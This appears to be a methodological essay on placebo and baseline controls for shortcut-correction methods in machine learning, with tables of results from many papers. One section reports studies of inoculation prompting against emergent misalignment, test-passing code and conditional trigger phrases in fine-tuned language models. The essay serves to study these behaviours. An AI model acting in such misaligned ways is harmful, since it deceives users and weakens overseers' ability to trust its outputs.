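| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real description | 79.5 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 84.0 | 75.5 |
| Placebo description | 78.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 75.0 |
| Difference | +1.5 | −0.5 | +2.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

The mean difference is 0.5 points, with a 90 percent interval from −0.7 to 1.7. The interval includes zero, so an ordinary test finds no significant difference. The equivalence test also fails with a margin of one point, which means five seeds are too few to decide. The same data would pass with a margin of two points, so the experimenter has to fix the margin before seeing the results. The margin should depend on the size of the gain in dispute. For a gain of eight points, like HINT's, passing with a one-point margin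 would mean that content accounts for at most about an eighth of the gain.

The example also shows why it helps to pair runs by seed. Accuracy varies by about ten points between seeds, but mostly in the same direction for both descriptions, so the variation largely cancels in the differences. If the experimenter treated the two rows as independent samples, the interval would run from −3.7 to 4.7. Pairing helps less if the two runs for a seed soon diverge, but using the same seeds takes no extra work.

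### Later studies with random and arbitrary guidance

The 2020 result does not hold for all methods of this kind. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combines several training objectives based on human cues. These objectives train the model to answer correctly when given only the important regions, be uncertain when given only the unimportant ones, put little weight on unimportant regions, and match the human importance scores. The paper tests the model on questions whose answer frequencies differ from those in training, and estimates uncertainty by resampling both the trained models and the test questions, which accounts for variation between runs. On CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes, accuracy was 36.8 percent for the baseline, 43.8 percent with human cues and 33.3 percent with random ones.

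Random cues made the model worse than the baseline here, because a model trained to answer without the relevant object, and to be uncertain when it sees that object, learns something false. Real guidance therefore beat the placebo by 10.5 points but the baseline by only 7.0. Another of Ying and colleagues' comparisons gives a fairer estimate of how much of that gain was generic. In it, the model practised answering with random subsets of the regions, had no other guidance, and reached 39.1 percent. By that standard, about a third of the gain was generic and 4.7 points depended on the content. A harmful placebo can make weak guidance look good, so a study should always report the baseline next to the placebo.

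Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, raise a different objection, that the human cues in such experiments were often wrong. The models process a list of objects that a detector found in the image, rather than the image itself. In GQA, another question-answering dataset, the list contained everything relevant for only 30 percent of the training questions. The usual procedure also marks any object that overlaps with the right place in the image as important, whatever the object is. It marked 5.4 objects per question on average, compared with 2.6 when the content had to match too.

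Reich and Schultz added the missing objects to the training data and matched cues by content. They tested on questions with complete information and shifted answer frequencies. The gain from VisFIS rose from 1.7 to 6.3 points, and the effect of HINT changed from a 1.1-point loss to a 1.6-point gain. On VQA-HAT, which has less explicit questions and sparser annotations, the same changes brought no consistent benefit. So when real guidance does no better than a placebo, the reason may be that its content did not reach the model intact. A text description can fail in the same way if the image-text model that applies it picks out the wrong images.

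Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, ran a placebo control on six methods at once. Their images of digits (DecoyMNIST) and clothes (DecoyFMNIST) have a grey square in one corner, whose shade gives away the class in training but is random in the test. Correct feedback marks the square, or the object itself in the case of HINT. Arbitrary feedback marks a small rectangle that touches neither. The first four methods penalize a model for depending on the marked pixels and differ in how they measure this. HINT rewards dependence on the marked pixels, and CE adds copies of the images in which those pixels are randomized. The numbers are changes in test accuracy, in points, compared with an uncorrected model:

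| Method | DecoyMNIST, arbitrary | DecoyMNIST, correct | DecoyFMNIST, arbitrary | DecoyFMNIST, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +3.3 | +19.9 | +1.4 | +31.1 |
| RRR-G | −4.2 | +18.5 | +7.9 | +20.3 |
| RBR | −22.1 | +20.2 | −37.3 | +29.3 |
| CDEP | +17.8 | +18.2 | +12.2 | +18.4 |
| HINT | +4.1 | +17.7 | −3.2 | −0.1 |
| CE | +0.3 | +20.0 | −1.2 | +29.4 |

With correct feedback, all six methods appear to work about equally well on the digits. With arbitrary feedback, CDEP keeps 98 percent of its gain on the digits but only two thirds on clothes. CE, the method most similar to corrections that add edited images, keeps almost none of its gain on the digits. A placebo result for one method and dataset therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

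The same experiments suggest that measuring grounding with the quantity a method trains on can overstate the improvement. RRR penalizes gradients in the marked area. Friedrich and colleagues found that after RRR training on the digits, gradient-based explanations highlighted none of the grey square, down from 23 percent. LIME, an explanation method that RRR does not use, still highlighted 32 percent of it, down from 60 percent. HINT also trains on gradients, so its advantage in grounding may come partly from the measure.

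### Irrelevant prompts in language models

Inoculation prompting is a recent technique for language models in which the guidance is text. Developers use it when fine-tuning data teaches a model something unwanted along with something useful. They add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, and leave the instruction out when they use the model. The idea is that if the model already shows the trait when asked, training is less likely to make it show the trait in general.

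In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that comes very close to testing a placebo description for a shortcut. They fine-tuned a model to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores and all others had low ones. The test data reversed this relationship. With the best version of a training prompt that described reviews in the ambiance category as having higher sentiment, the model recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Prompts with the same statement about food or shoe size did much worse, on average over at least ten runs. When the unwanted trait was instead writing code that only passes the visible tests, unrelated instructions, such as a ban on C#, also did much worse than the real ones.

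Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used a placebo that more closely matched the real prompt. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Their real prompt told the model that it writes code, that the code often has a subtle error, and that it is otherwise helpful and honest. The placebo kept the first and last parts but replaced the statement about errors with one that users often ask for code. Only the real prompt reduced misalignment.

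But irrelevant prompts can also suppress traits. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) repeated seven experiments from the two papers with additional prompts, including irrelevant ones such as the fact that Venus spins clockwise. In five of the seven, irrelevant prompts moderately or strongly suppressed some traits. They argue that any fixed phrase in the training prompts can become a trigger, whatever it means. The model learns to show a trait when the phrase is present and shows it less without it. This also affects traits that the developers want to keep. They do not think this explains the whole effect of inoculation, but they recommend irrelevant prompts as a standard baseline.

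*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* includes a placebo baseline, and the real prompts reduced misalignment more than the placebos did. It also reports an equivalence test, which found that inoculation works equally well, to within three percentage points, for models with different pretraining. That margin is generous, since inoculation lowered the rate of misaligned answers by only about seven points in total.

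A method that beats its placebo may still leave the unwanted behaviour in place. In *Conditional misalignment (2026)*, inoculation reduced a model's misaligned answers from 11 to 2 percent when there was no system prompt, but some system prompts raised the rate to 13 percent. Similarly, Wichers and colleagues found that when the test prompt told models to use the ambiance shortcut, the inoculated model did so more than a model trained without inoculation. The content of the prompt clearly mattered in both cases, but it changed the conditions under which the behaviour appears.

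### How many descriptions to test

Small changes in wording can have large effects. One training prompt that Wichers and colleagues used against flattery told the model to behave as if the user's solution was right. When they replaced the word "behave" with "respond", the prompt lost much of its effect. Tan and colleagues found that prompts mentioning malice worked better than prompts mentioning evil. Placebos vary as well. In Riché and Warncke's experiment with insecure code, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced misalignment, so the choice of placebo could have decided the conclusion. (They trained only one model per prompt, so some of the variation may be due to the seed.)

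A claim about descriptions in general therefore needs a sample of descriptions as well as a sample of seeds. With *D* descriptions and *S* separate runs for each, the variance of the average accuracy is

σ_d²/*D* + σ_s²/(*D* × *S*)

where σ_d is the standard deviation between descriptions and σ_s the standard deviation between runs with the same description. Suppose they are two points and one point. Ten runs with a single description give a standard error of 2.0 points, and no number of further runs would bring it below 2. Ten runs spread over five descriptions give a standard error of 0.95.

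A developer who wants to know only whether one particular description worked doesn't need variants of that description, but does need several placebos, because they represent irrelevant guidance in general. A simple test is to rank the real description among the placebos. If its content made no difference, it would rank first against 19 placebos one time in 20, so ranking first corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. With a single placebo, it would rank first half the time.

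## Controls for reweighting by a description

A correction that reweights training images according to a phrase needs a placebo too. It also needs other controls, because the new weights can balance the classes and their effect can depend on how strongly the training is regularized. *Clarify*, a system by Lee and colleagues, is a useful example because they report several of the comparisons needed to separate these causes.

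### How Clarify uses a phrase

A Clarify user looks at validation images from one class, split into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, and types a phrase describing what the wrong ones have in common. CLIP then scores each image against the phrase. The user can set the threshold for a match or let the system pick the one that best separates errors from correct predictions.

The system also shows an error score for the phrase, 2 × (*a* − 0.5), where *a* is the accuracy of predicting errors from whether examples match the phrase, with errors and correct predictions counting equally. An uninformative phrase scores zero. If 80 percent of the errors match the phrase and 90 percent of the correct predictions don't, *a* is 0.85 and the score is 0.7.

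For retraining, the phrase and threshold divide the training images of that class into matches, *D*₊, and non-matches, *D*₋. Clarify keeps CLIP's image network frozen and trains only a final linear layer *f* on top of it, with the loss

max(*L*(*f*, *D*₊), *L*(*f*, *D*₋))

where *L* is the average loss over a subset. In CelebA, the phrase "men" would ideally separate the 1,387 blond men from the 22,880 blond women. Under an average loss, the men have less than 6 percent of the weight within their class. The maximum gives them all of it for as long as their average loss is higher than the women's.

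As printed, the formula covers only the class that the user described. A classifier trained on that class alone could predict it for every image, so training must also include the other class, presumably as another subset in the maximum. The loss would then also shift weight between the classes, which would help a rare class even if the phrase were useless.

Lee and colleagues recruited 26 people online, who needed no knowledge of machine learning and spent an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset. Worst-group accuracy after retraining averaged 69.8 percent on Waterbirds and 83.7 percent on CelebA. The researchers also wrote phrases themselves for 31 ImageNet classes. In the class "sliding door", for instance, the original classifier recognised doors inside buildings but missed all those on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the 31 hard subsets from 21.1 to 28.7 percent, while overall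 accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

### How much of the gain balancing explains

Lee and colleagues trained several comparison models on the same frozen features from the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. One comparison, worst-class loss, uses the same kind of loss as Clarify but with whole classes instead of subsets, so it needs no descriptive phrase. Group DRO and DFR, the two methods that use true group labels, serve as a ceiling.

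| Training | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 31.1 | 95.4 | 63.4 | 96.0 |
| ERM, balanced classes | 65.8 | 93.4 | 48.6 | 95.2 |
| Worst-class loss | 56.9 | 94.1 | 55.9 | 95.8 |
| Clarify, average participant | 83.7 | 93.2 | 69.8 | 84.1 |
| Group DRO | 89.2 | 91.8 | 81.3 | 88.1 |
| DFR | 90.6 | 91.9 | 78.7 | 90.8 |

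On CelebA, Clarify gained 52.6 points over ERM, but balancing the classes gained 34.7 without any phrase. At most 17.9 points, about a third of the gain, can be due to the phrase. Using the worst-class loss as the control leaves 26.8 points, about half. The worst-class loss matches Clarify's procedure more closely, but class balancing gains more, so a claim that people's descriptions were needed should be judged against class balancing.

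CLIP without further training is an even stronger baseline. It classifies a face by comparing the image with the names of the two classes, and it reached 74.0 percent accuracy on CelebA's worst group, though only 81.9 percent on average. So part of Clarify's gain came from reversing the drop in worst-group accuracy caused by ordinary training on top of CLIP.

The Waterbirds results look quite different, because balancing the classes lowered worst-group accuracy by 14.8 points. The group sizes suggest why. Among training images with the same value of the shortcut, the odds between the two labels show how strongly the shortcut favours one of them. Balancing multiplies the weight of the rarer class by 3.3 in Waterbirds and 5.7 in CelebA, which changes these odds:

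| Training images | Odds before balancing | Odds after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Birds on land backgrounds | 62 to 1 for landbird | 19 to 1 for landbird |
| Birds on water backgrounds | 5.7 to 1 for waterbird | 19 to 1 for waterbird |
| Men | 48 to 1 for not blond | 8.4 to 1 for not blond |
| Women | 3.1 to 1 for not blond | 1.8 to 1 for blond |

In CelebA, balancing greatly reduces the odds against blond men and creates no comparable problem for any other group. In Waterbirds, balancing helps waterbirds on land but more than triples the odds against landbirds on water, which probably became the new worst group.

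Clarify therefore beat class balancing by 21.2 points in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but plain ERM by only 6.4. As with the harmful random cues in visual question answering, the smaller number is the better measure of the gain. Average accuracy also fell by 11.9 points, almost twice as much as worst-group accuracy rose, so the retrained classifiers made many more mistakes on ordinary images. With a larger CLIP network and phrases written by the researchers, average accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, but worst-group accuracy also rose less, from 79.5 to 81.8 percent.

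### Choosing phrases by their results

Participants could submit several phrases, and the averages of 69.8 and 83.7 percent include only each person's best phrase. Lee and colleagues chose that phrase by worst-group accuracy, the same measure they report. In ordinary use, Clarify would instead keep the phrase with the highest error score.

The winning phrases for CelebA include "red" (twice), "pink", "smiles" and "glasses". Only 7 of the 26 mention gender, the known shortcut, compared with more than half of the phrases that the paper lists for their high error scores.

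This doesn't prove that the winners succeeded by luck. A phrase affects training through how it divides the images, and it can divide them usefully without naming the shortcut. "Smiles" would partly separate women from men if the women in these photographs smile more often. "Red" might pick out darker shades of blond, and several participants found that the classifiers had trouble with "dirty blonde" hair. A researcher can check this by counting the blond men on each side of the threshold, which requires only the group labels that CelebA already has.

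But choosing the best of several results produces a gain by itself. The published lists contain about a hundred phrases for CelebA, or nearly four per participant. The best of four random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about one standard deviation above the mean. If irrelevant phrases produced results with a standard deviation of six points, picking the best of four would add about six points, almost as much as Clarify's gain over ERM on Waterbirds. The best participant reached 82.5 percent on Waterbirds, above the 81.3 percent of Group DRO with perfect group labels, which is another sign of this effect.

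A fair placebo has to select its best phrase in the same way. For each participant, the experimenter would take one irrelevant phrase for every phrase that person wrote, run each through CLIP, set the thresholds in the same way, retrain, and keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy. The threshold matters because the system places it where it best separates errors from correct predictions, so even an irrelevant phrase can pick up a little information about the errors.

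The Clarify paper does not include irrelevant phrases or random splits in its main experiments or appendices. Its closest test is a comparison with Bias-to-Text, which automatically extracts keywords from captions of misclassified images. Lee and colleagues applied the same reweighting to its top keywords for ImageNet, and accuracy on the resulting hard subsets fell from 45.2 to 44.3 percent. This suggests that reweighting by just any phrase doesn't guarantee an improvement. However, the keywords were not meant to be irrelevant. They also defined different subsets from Clarify's phrases, with a starting accuracy more than twice as high, so the two changes in accuracy are not comparable.

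The ImageNet result also has a selection problem. Lee and colleagues wrote the phrases while looking at errors on the validation images, then measured the improvement on subsets of the same images. Some of those errors will have been accidents of one particular model, and almost any retraining would correct a few of them. The original classifier also did worse on the matching subsets of ImageNet-V2, a separately collected test set, in 25 of the 31 classes, so the difficulty of these subsets was not purely accidental. To show that the same is true of the gain, they would have to compare the original and retrained classifiers on ImageNet-V2, along with a classifier retrained using placebo phrases.

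### What each control rules out

No single comparison run can exclude every generic explanation. Each of these has a different job:

| Control | What it has in common with the correction | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Class balancing | More weight for the rarer class | Whether the gain comes from the imbalance between classes |
| Same loss without the phrase | A worst-case loss, applied to whole classes | Whether the gain comes from the type of loss |
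| Random split | The loss and the sizes of the subsets | Whether any division of the class would do |
| Placebo phrase | CLIP scores, thresholds and the choice among phrases as well | Whether any visually coherent division would do |
| True group labels | The loss | How much a perfect description could achieve |

Even a random split of a class gives hard images extra weight. The two subsets have the same expected loss, but Clarify takes the larger of their losses separately for each minibatch, the small set of images used in one training step. In each step, one subset will always happen to contain harder images.

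The subsets must also have the same sizes as the real ones. Suppose the experimenter reweights a class of *n* images so that both subsets have equal total weight, a variant Lee and colleagues also tried. If one subset contains a share *p* of the images, the weighted class carries about as much statistical information as 4*p*(1 − *p*)*n* equally weighted images. An even split loses nothing, but splitting blond people into men and women leaves the equivalent of 22 percent of the images. A placebo phrase that happened to match half of the blond images would therefore be a much milder intervention than the real one.

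Methods that use group labels, such as DFR and Group DRO, provide a ceiling for judging the size of a gain. On CelebA, Clarify closed 72 percent of the gap between class balancing and DFR. On Waterbirds, it closed 36 percent of the gap between ERM and Group DRO. A correction can reach the ceiling even if most of its gain comes from class balancing, so this comparison can't replace the other controls.

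Clarify's users see the classifier's errors before they write a description, so Just Train Twice (JTT) would also be a suitable control, to test whether the description helps more than the errors alone. JTT trains a classifier briefly, then trains a new one with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. In a comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy averaged 74.1 percent over four datasets, about two points below class balancing and barely above ERM. If reweighting by a description does much better than JTT, the advantage can't come merely from marking the examples the classifier got wrong.

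### Balancing and last-layer retraining without descriptions

Clarify trains only a final layer, and other researchers have measured what this kind of training achieves without any description. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, trained networks with ERM and then retrained the last layer on held-out data, either as it was, with balanced classes or with balanced groups. Balancing the groups is DFR. The worst-group accuracies are averages over three runs:

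| Held-out data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Balanced classes | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Balanced groups | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Balancing the classes accounts for about 70 percent of the improvement on CelebA and 94 percent on CivilComments. It accounts for almost none on MultiNLI, where the classes are already the same size. This makes MultiNLI useful for testing descriptions. However, ERM trained on all of the data, including the held-out part, reached 69.2 percent there, so most of DFR's apparent gain only makes up for the training data it set aside. The Waterbirds figures are hard to interpret because each kind of bird already appears equally often on land and water in the held-out data, so even "unbalanced" retraining removes the correlation.

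The same paper also varied the amount of worst-group data while keeping the total fixed and the classes balanced. With only a quarter of the worst-group examples that DFR uses, the last layer achieved 67 percent of the possible improvement over ERM on average. A phrase that finds only a small part of the hard group could therefore raise accuracy a lot, so a large gain does not show that the phrase identified the group well.

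LaBonte and colleagues also ran a random-selection control. Their method, SELF, fine-tunes the last layer on a small set of examples, and its best version picks those on which the finished network disagrees most with an earlier stage of its training. On CelebA, this version reached 83.9 percent, compared with 73.7 for class-balanced retraining on all the held-out data. Randomly chosen examples reached 80.2 percent, so nearly two thirds of the gain did not depend on how SELF chose its examples. The random results had a standard deviation of 6.4 points over three runs, so the true share could easily be much larger or smaller. Random selection did as well as SELF on CivilComments but fell almost six points short on MultiNLI.

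Later work found class balancing less dependable as a control than these results suggest. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, compared three ways of balancing classes while fine-tuning whole networks. Two of the methods, sampling the rarer class more often and giving it more weight in the loss, worked at first on CelebA and CivilComments, but as training went on, worst-group accuracy collapsed to the level of no balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe the networks memorized the smallest group because they saw the same few examples so often.

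Discarding examples from the larger class avoided the collapse and worked well on CelebA, but it hurt performance on Waterbirds. Matching the number of waterbirds requires discarding about 70 percent of the landbirds, which leaves only around 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, a mixture of the approaches did better than any of them alone. It discards some of the larger class, then samples the rarer class more often to make up the difference.

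Idrissi and colleagues got good results from more frequent sampling on the same datasets, but they used group labels to tune it, including when to stop training. LaBonte and colleagues trained to completion with standard settings, but note that well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent the collapse. The control should therefore have the same number of settings and the same stopping rule as the correction, and ideally use the best available balancing method.

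### Why regularization needs a two-by-two design

Regularization poses a harder problem, because its effect can depend on the loss. Group DRO, whose loss Clarify's resembles, provides the clearest example. On CelebA, it did no better than ERM with standard regularization. Sagawa and colleagues then trained both with a much stronger L2 penalty, which discourages large weights in the network. They did the same on Waterbirds. On MultiNLI the penalty did not help, so they stopped training early instead. This gives four worst-group accuracies for each dataset:

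| Dataset and type of regularization | ERM, standard | Group DRO, standard | ERM, strong | Group DRO, strong | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, L2 penalty | 41.1 | 41.1 | 37.8 | 86.7 | 48.9 |
| Waterbirds, L2 penalty | 60.0 | 76.9 | 21.3 | 84.6 | 46.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 | 11.0 |

The interaction is the effect of Group DRO under strong regularization minus its effect under standard regularization. On CelebA, changing only the loss gained nothing and changing only the regularization lost 3.3 points, but changing both gained 45.6. This gain can't be meaningfully divided between the two changes, because changing the loss adds 48.9 points if the regularization has already been changed and none if it hasn't.

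The training accuracies explain the pattern. Under the strong penalty, neither network could fit all of the CelebA training data. ERM fit the rare group poorly, getting only 40.4 percent of its training examples right, while group DRO got at least 93.4 percent right in every group. With standard regularization, both networks could fit all the groups.

Group DRO can help without strong regularization. On Waterbirds, it beat ERM by 16.9 points with standard regularization and by 63.3 points with strong regularization. But most of that increase came from ERM dropping to 21.3 percent, while group DRO improved by only 7.7 points. Reporting only the strongly regularized results would exaggerate how much the new loss contributes.

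The same problem can affect a correction like Clarify, which trains a linear layer. Idrissi and colleagues cite a known result about logistic regression: if a linear rule can separate the training data perfectly, unregularized training converges to the rule with the widest margin, regardless of how the examples are weighted. So if CLIP's features separate the training images, reweighting by a phrase can influence the final layer only if training stops early or something else restrains it. Discarding examples can still change the rule, because it can remove the examples that determine the margin. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, allowing only weakly regularized runs lowered Group DRO's performance by 10.3 points on average, but the drop was only 1.5 points when they had discarded examples until all groups were the same size.

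To test a description, an experimenter should therefore run the real phrase and the placebo phrase under both standard and strong regularization. If the real phrase beats the placebo by a similar margin under both, its effect doesn't depend on which regularization is used. If it beats the placebo only under strong regularization, the experimenter can claim only that the phrase helps in combination with strong regularization. My attribution of 34.7 of the 52.6 points in Clarify's CelebA gain to balancing has the same weakness, because it assumes balancing comes first. Only a run with the phrase but without any balancing could show whether the order matters.

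### The same retraining with different groups

Another way to isolate the effect of content is to keep the retraining procedure fixed and change only the source of the groups. Ravuru and Srivastava did this with BERT on CivilComments. In *UNMASK*, their pipeline, a language model proposes the text features as short computer programs, and those that pass a statistical filter and the test with edited texts define groups for DFR. They compared these groups with three simpler choices, using three runs each:

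| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 59.0 | 1.3 |
| Ten words most strongly associated with a label | 64.8 | 6.9 |
| Language model's proposals without filtering | 65.1 | 4.2 |
| Associated words after statistical filtering | 68.2 | 0.9 |
| *UNMASK* | 71.8 | 1.9 |

The ten words in the simplest version were all insults, and none referred to the identities that make up the shortcut in this dataset. Retraining on groups based on these words still gained 5.8 points, compared with 12.9 for *UNMASK*. One likely reason is that DFR makes the groups equally large, which also balances toxic and non-toxic comments regardless of the features. Comparing the four sources largely removes this generic effect, and *UNMASK* still leads the best alternative by 3.7 points. Adding random groups would be useful because insults are relevant to toxicity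 and so are not a true placebo. The two lowest results also vary too much between runs to show exactly how large the generic effect is.

The ranking depends on the retraining method too. Ravuru and Srivastava also tried a product of experts, which trains the classifier together with a small model given only the suspect features, so that the classifier gains less from learning them. With this method, worst-group accuracy was 66.0 percent for *UNMASK*'s features and 69.3 percent for the ten insults, but accuracy averaged over all 16 combinations of identity and label differed by only 0.4 points. *UNMASK*'s features made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments that mention an identity and less accurate on toxic ones, and the worst group was a toxic one. A difference in worst-group accuracy can therefore come from moving errors between groups, even when the average barely changes.

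Their experiment on IMDB film reviews comes closer to testing useless guidance. They applied the debiasing methods to eight sets of sentiment words that had failed the check for whether the classifier used them as shortcuts. Accuracy was 92.1 percent before debiasing, 91.9 percent after DFR, and 92.0 percent after the product of experts. On reviews and posts from other sources, DFR's effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 3.7, in a single run.

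Retraining on the wrong features brought no general improvement in this experiment, which is some evidence that DFR's gains elsewhere are not purely generic. The evidence is limited because the experiment measured average accuracy, and generic gains in this field mostly appear in the worst group. A sharper test would be to give DFR equally useless features on CivilComments, which has a hard group to improve.

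## Controls for edited and generated training data

Adding new images changes more than reweighting existing ones does. For example, a correction could add 1,001 generated pictures of waterbirds on land to the Waterbirds training set, so that waterbirds appear equally often on both backgrounds. This weakens the link between background and label, so a rule that used only the background would be right on 79 percent of the training images instead of 95 percent. But the new pictures also enlarge the training set by a fifth, raise the share of waterbirds from 23 to 36 percent, and come from a generator that learned what birds look like from a far larger collection of images. Any of these changes could improve accuracy on waterbirds on land.

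### A control arm for each ingredient

The simplest control adds copies of existing images. In the example, it would add 1,001 copies of waterbird images, 951 on water and 50 on land, to keep the original proportions of backgrounds among waterbirds. The dataset then has the same size and class proportions as the corrected one but no new visual information.

A control with class-level prompts, such as "a photo of a waterbird", also includes the generator's style and outside knowledge. That knowledge may help the classifier recognise birds without making it rely less on the background. The style can become a new shortcut if all the generated pictures show waterbirds, because a synthetic look then predicts the label. It is therefore safer to generate pictures of both classes in every arm.

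Class-level prompts can produce control pictures that contain the shortcut. Ghosh and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, usually draws dog sleds with dogs, often even when the prompt asks for no dog. Training on such pictures strengthens the shortcut, which makes a targeted correction look better by comparison. The experimenter should therefore count how often the shortcut matches the label in the control pictures, and select a set where they match as often as in the original data.

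If the correction edits photographs, the equivalent control runs them through the same editor with a prompt that describes what they already show. These control edits can also change the shortcut by accident. Alavi used such edits as a reference when testing for suspected shortcuts, and up to 23 percent of the accepted ones changed the kind of background. In UrbanCars, about 68 percent changed the co-occurring object, compared with 69 to 73 percent of the targeted edits. Training on these supposedly neutral edits could therefore break the link between that object and the label nearly as well as the real correction.

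The closest equivalent to a placebo description is an edit to an irrelevant attribute, such as the time of day, using the same editor and filter as the real edit. Because the filter may reject more edits of one kind than the other, the arms should contain equal numbers of accepted images.

| Control arm | What it shares with the correction |
|---|---|
| Copies of existing images | Number of images, class shares |
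| Class-level prompts | The same, plus the generator's style and knowledge |
| Editor with no change requested | Number of images, class shares, traces of editing |
| Edit of an irrelevant attribute | The same, plus a visible change and the filter's selection |

The correction should differ from the last arm only in breaking the link between shortcut and label. How far it breaks the link also matters. In Alavi's linear model, logistic regression gives a shortcut a weight proportional to log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of training images in which the shortcut agrees with the label. Lowering agreement from 95 to 79 percent reduces the log term from 2.9 to 1.3, and the term reaches zero only at 50 percent agreement.

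Alavi found a similar effect in networks trained to tell cats from dogs in images with four artificial shortcuts. Randomizing all four in every training image gave 70.9 percent worst-group accuracy, but randomizing them in half the images gave only 40.3 percent. A correction that targets the right feature can therefore look no better than a placebo if it changes too few images.

### Untargeted images in ASPIRE

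The CelebA result in which untargeted images achieved about a third of *ASPIRE*'s gain was only one of many comparisons. Ghosh and colleagues combined *ASPIRE* and two untargeted methods, one by Azizi and colleagues and one by Gowal and colleagues, with nine training methods on four datasets. Averaging the 36 worst-group accuracies gives a steadier picture than any single dataset:

| Images added | Average worst-group accuracy |
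|---|---|
| None | 66.5 |
| Azizi and colleagues' method | 63.5 |
| Gowal and colleagues' method | 68.6 |
| *ASPIRE*, edited photographs only | 65.8 |
| *ASPIRE*, full pipeline | 71.8 |

The better of the two untargeted methods gained 2.1 points, 40 percent of *ASPIRE*'s 5.3-point gain. The other reduced performance on the worst groups. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the method generating images similar to those it was conditioned on, which amplifies existing correlations. Compared with that method, *ASPIRE* would appear to gain 8.3 points. Either comparison isolates the effect of removing shortcuts only if the methods also use the same number of images, of similar quality.

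*ASPIRE* edits photographs to remove a suspected shortcut. More surprisingly, adding these edited photographs to the training data without the generated images gave slightly worse results on average than adding nothing. The gain therefore depended on the generator. The edits may have been too few or too poor in quality, or what the generator had learned about the classes may have produced much of the gain. An arm with as many edited photographs as generated images would help distinguish these explanations.

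### Untargeted images in AdaVision

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) has a better-matched control. It presents AdaVision, a tool for finding and repairing a classifier's failures. Users describe a suspected weakness in words, such as "banana on kitchen countertop", and CLIP retrieves matching photographs from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web images. Users mark the images the classifier gets wrong, and the tool searches for more like them.

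The researchers fine-tuned a large ImageNet classifier on 600 images from 30 such topics, which covered six classes. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on 600 images retrieved with the plain phrase "an image of" and the class name. Both sets consist of real photographs from the same source, so a generator's style plays no part. The table gives accuracies in percent:

| Test images | Before | Generic images | AdaVision images |
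|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired topics, from LAION-5B | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| Repaired topics, from Google | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| Control topics | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| The six classes in five other datasets | 78.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| All classes in those datasets | 77.7 | 78.0 | 78.2 |

Training on generic images produced 9.9 of the 18.6 points that AdaVision gained on the repaired topics in LAION-5B, and 4.1 of the 6.0 points it gained on the same six classes in other datasets. Those datasets include sketches and unusual photographs that have no particular connection to the topics. About two thirds of the improvement on them needed no topic description, so that improvement is weak evidence that AdaVision repaired the failures it had found.

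The remaining 8.7 points on the repaired topics may not come from the descriptions either. The AdaVision images came from searches for the model's mistakes, while the model failed on only 1.3 percent of the images that Gao and colleagues retrieved with a similarly generic phrase. At that rate, the generic set would contain about eight mistakes. A fairer control would use 600 misclassified images from the same classes but outside the repaired topics, to separate the effect of the descriptions from the effect of training on errors.

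Fine-tuning on only six classes may also make a model more likely to predict those classes. This would raise accuracy on every topic in the study, because a failure there means that the model missed one of the six. The 19 control topics help to check for this because they contain things that the model had confused with the repaired classes. For instance, it had mistaken lemons next to tea for consommé, so one control topic was consommé. Accuracy on the control topics did not fall after training on AdaVision images, which suggests that the repair did not simply reverse the confusion. But the control topics only provide additional test images, and nobody trained a model to repair an irrelevant topic as a placebo.

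### Prompts for hard, easy and ordinary images

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment closer to a placebo test. For each class, they trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors to separate a model's correct predictions from its mistakes. CLIP puts text in the same space, so they could also score captions. They subtracted the vector of a plain caption from each one, so that only the added details counted, and chose the caption that pointed most strongly towards the mistakes. For cats in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the hard caption was "a photo of a white cat on the grass" and the easy one was "a photo of a cat inside".

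In one experiment, researchers used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images per class from each type of caption (hard, easy and plain), then retrained the model's last layer separately with each set. The sets differed only in the content of the prompt. On real test images that resembled the hard caption, hard prompts raised accuracy more than plain ones did. Easy prompts had no such advantage on images that resembled the easy caption.

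This is good evidence that content mattered for the hard images. The result for easy images may only mean that the model had less to learn there, since its accuracy on them was already higher. Neither result shows that the model relied less on a shortcut. A model might recognise more white cats on grass because it had learned to use grass as evidence for "cat".

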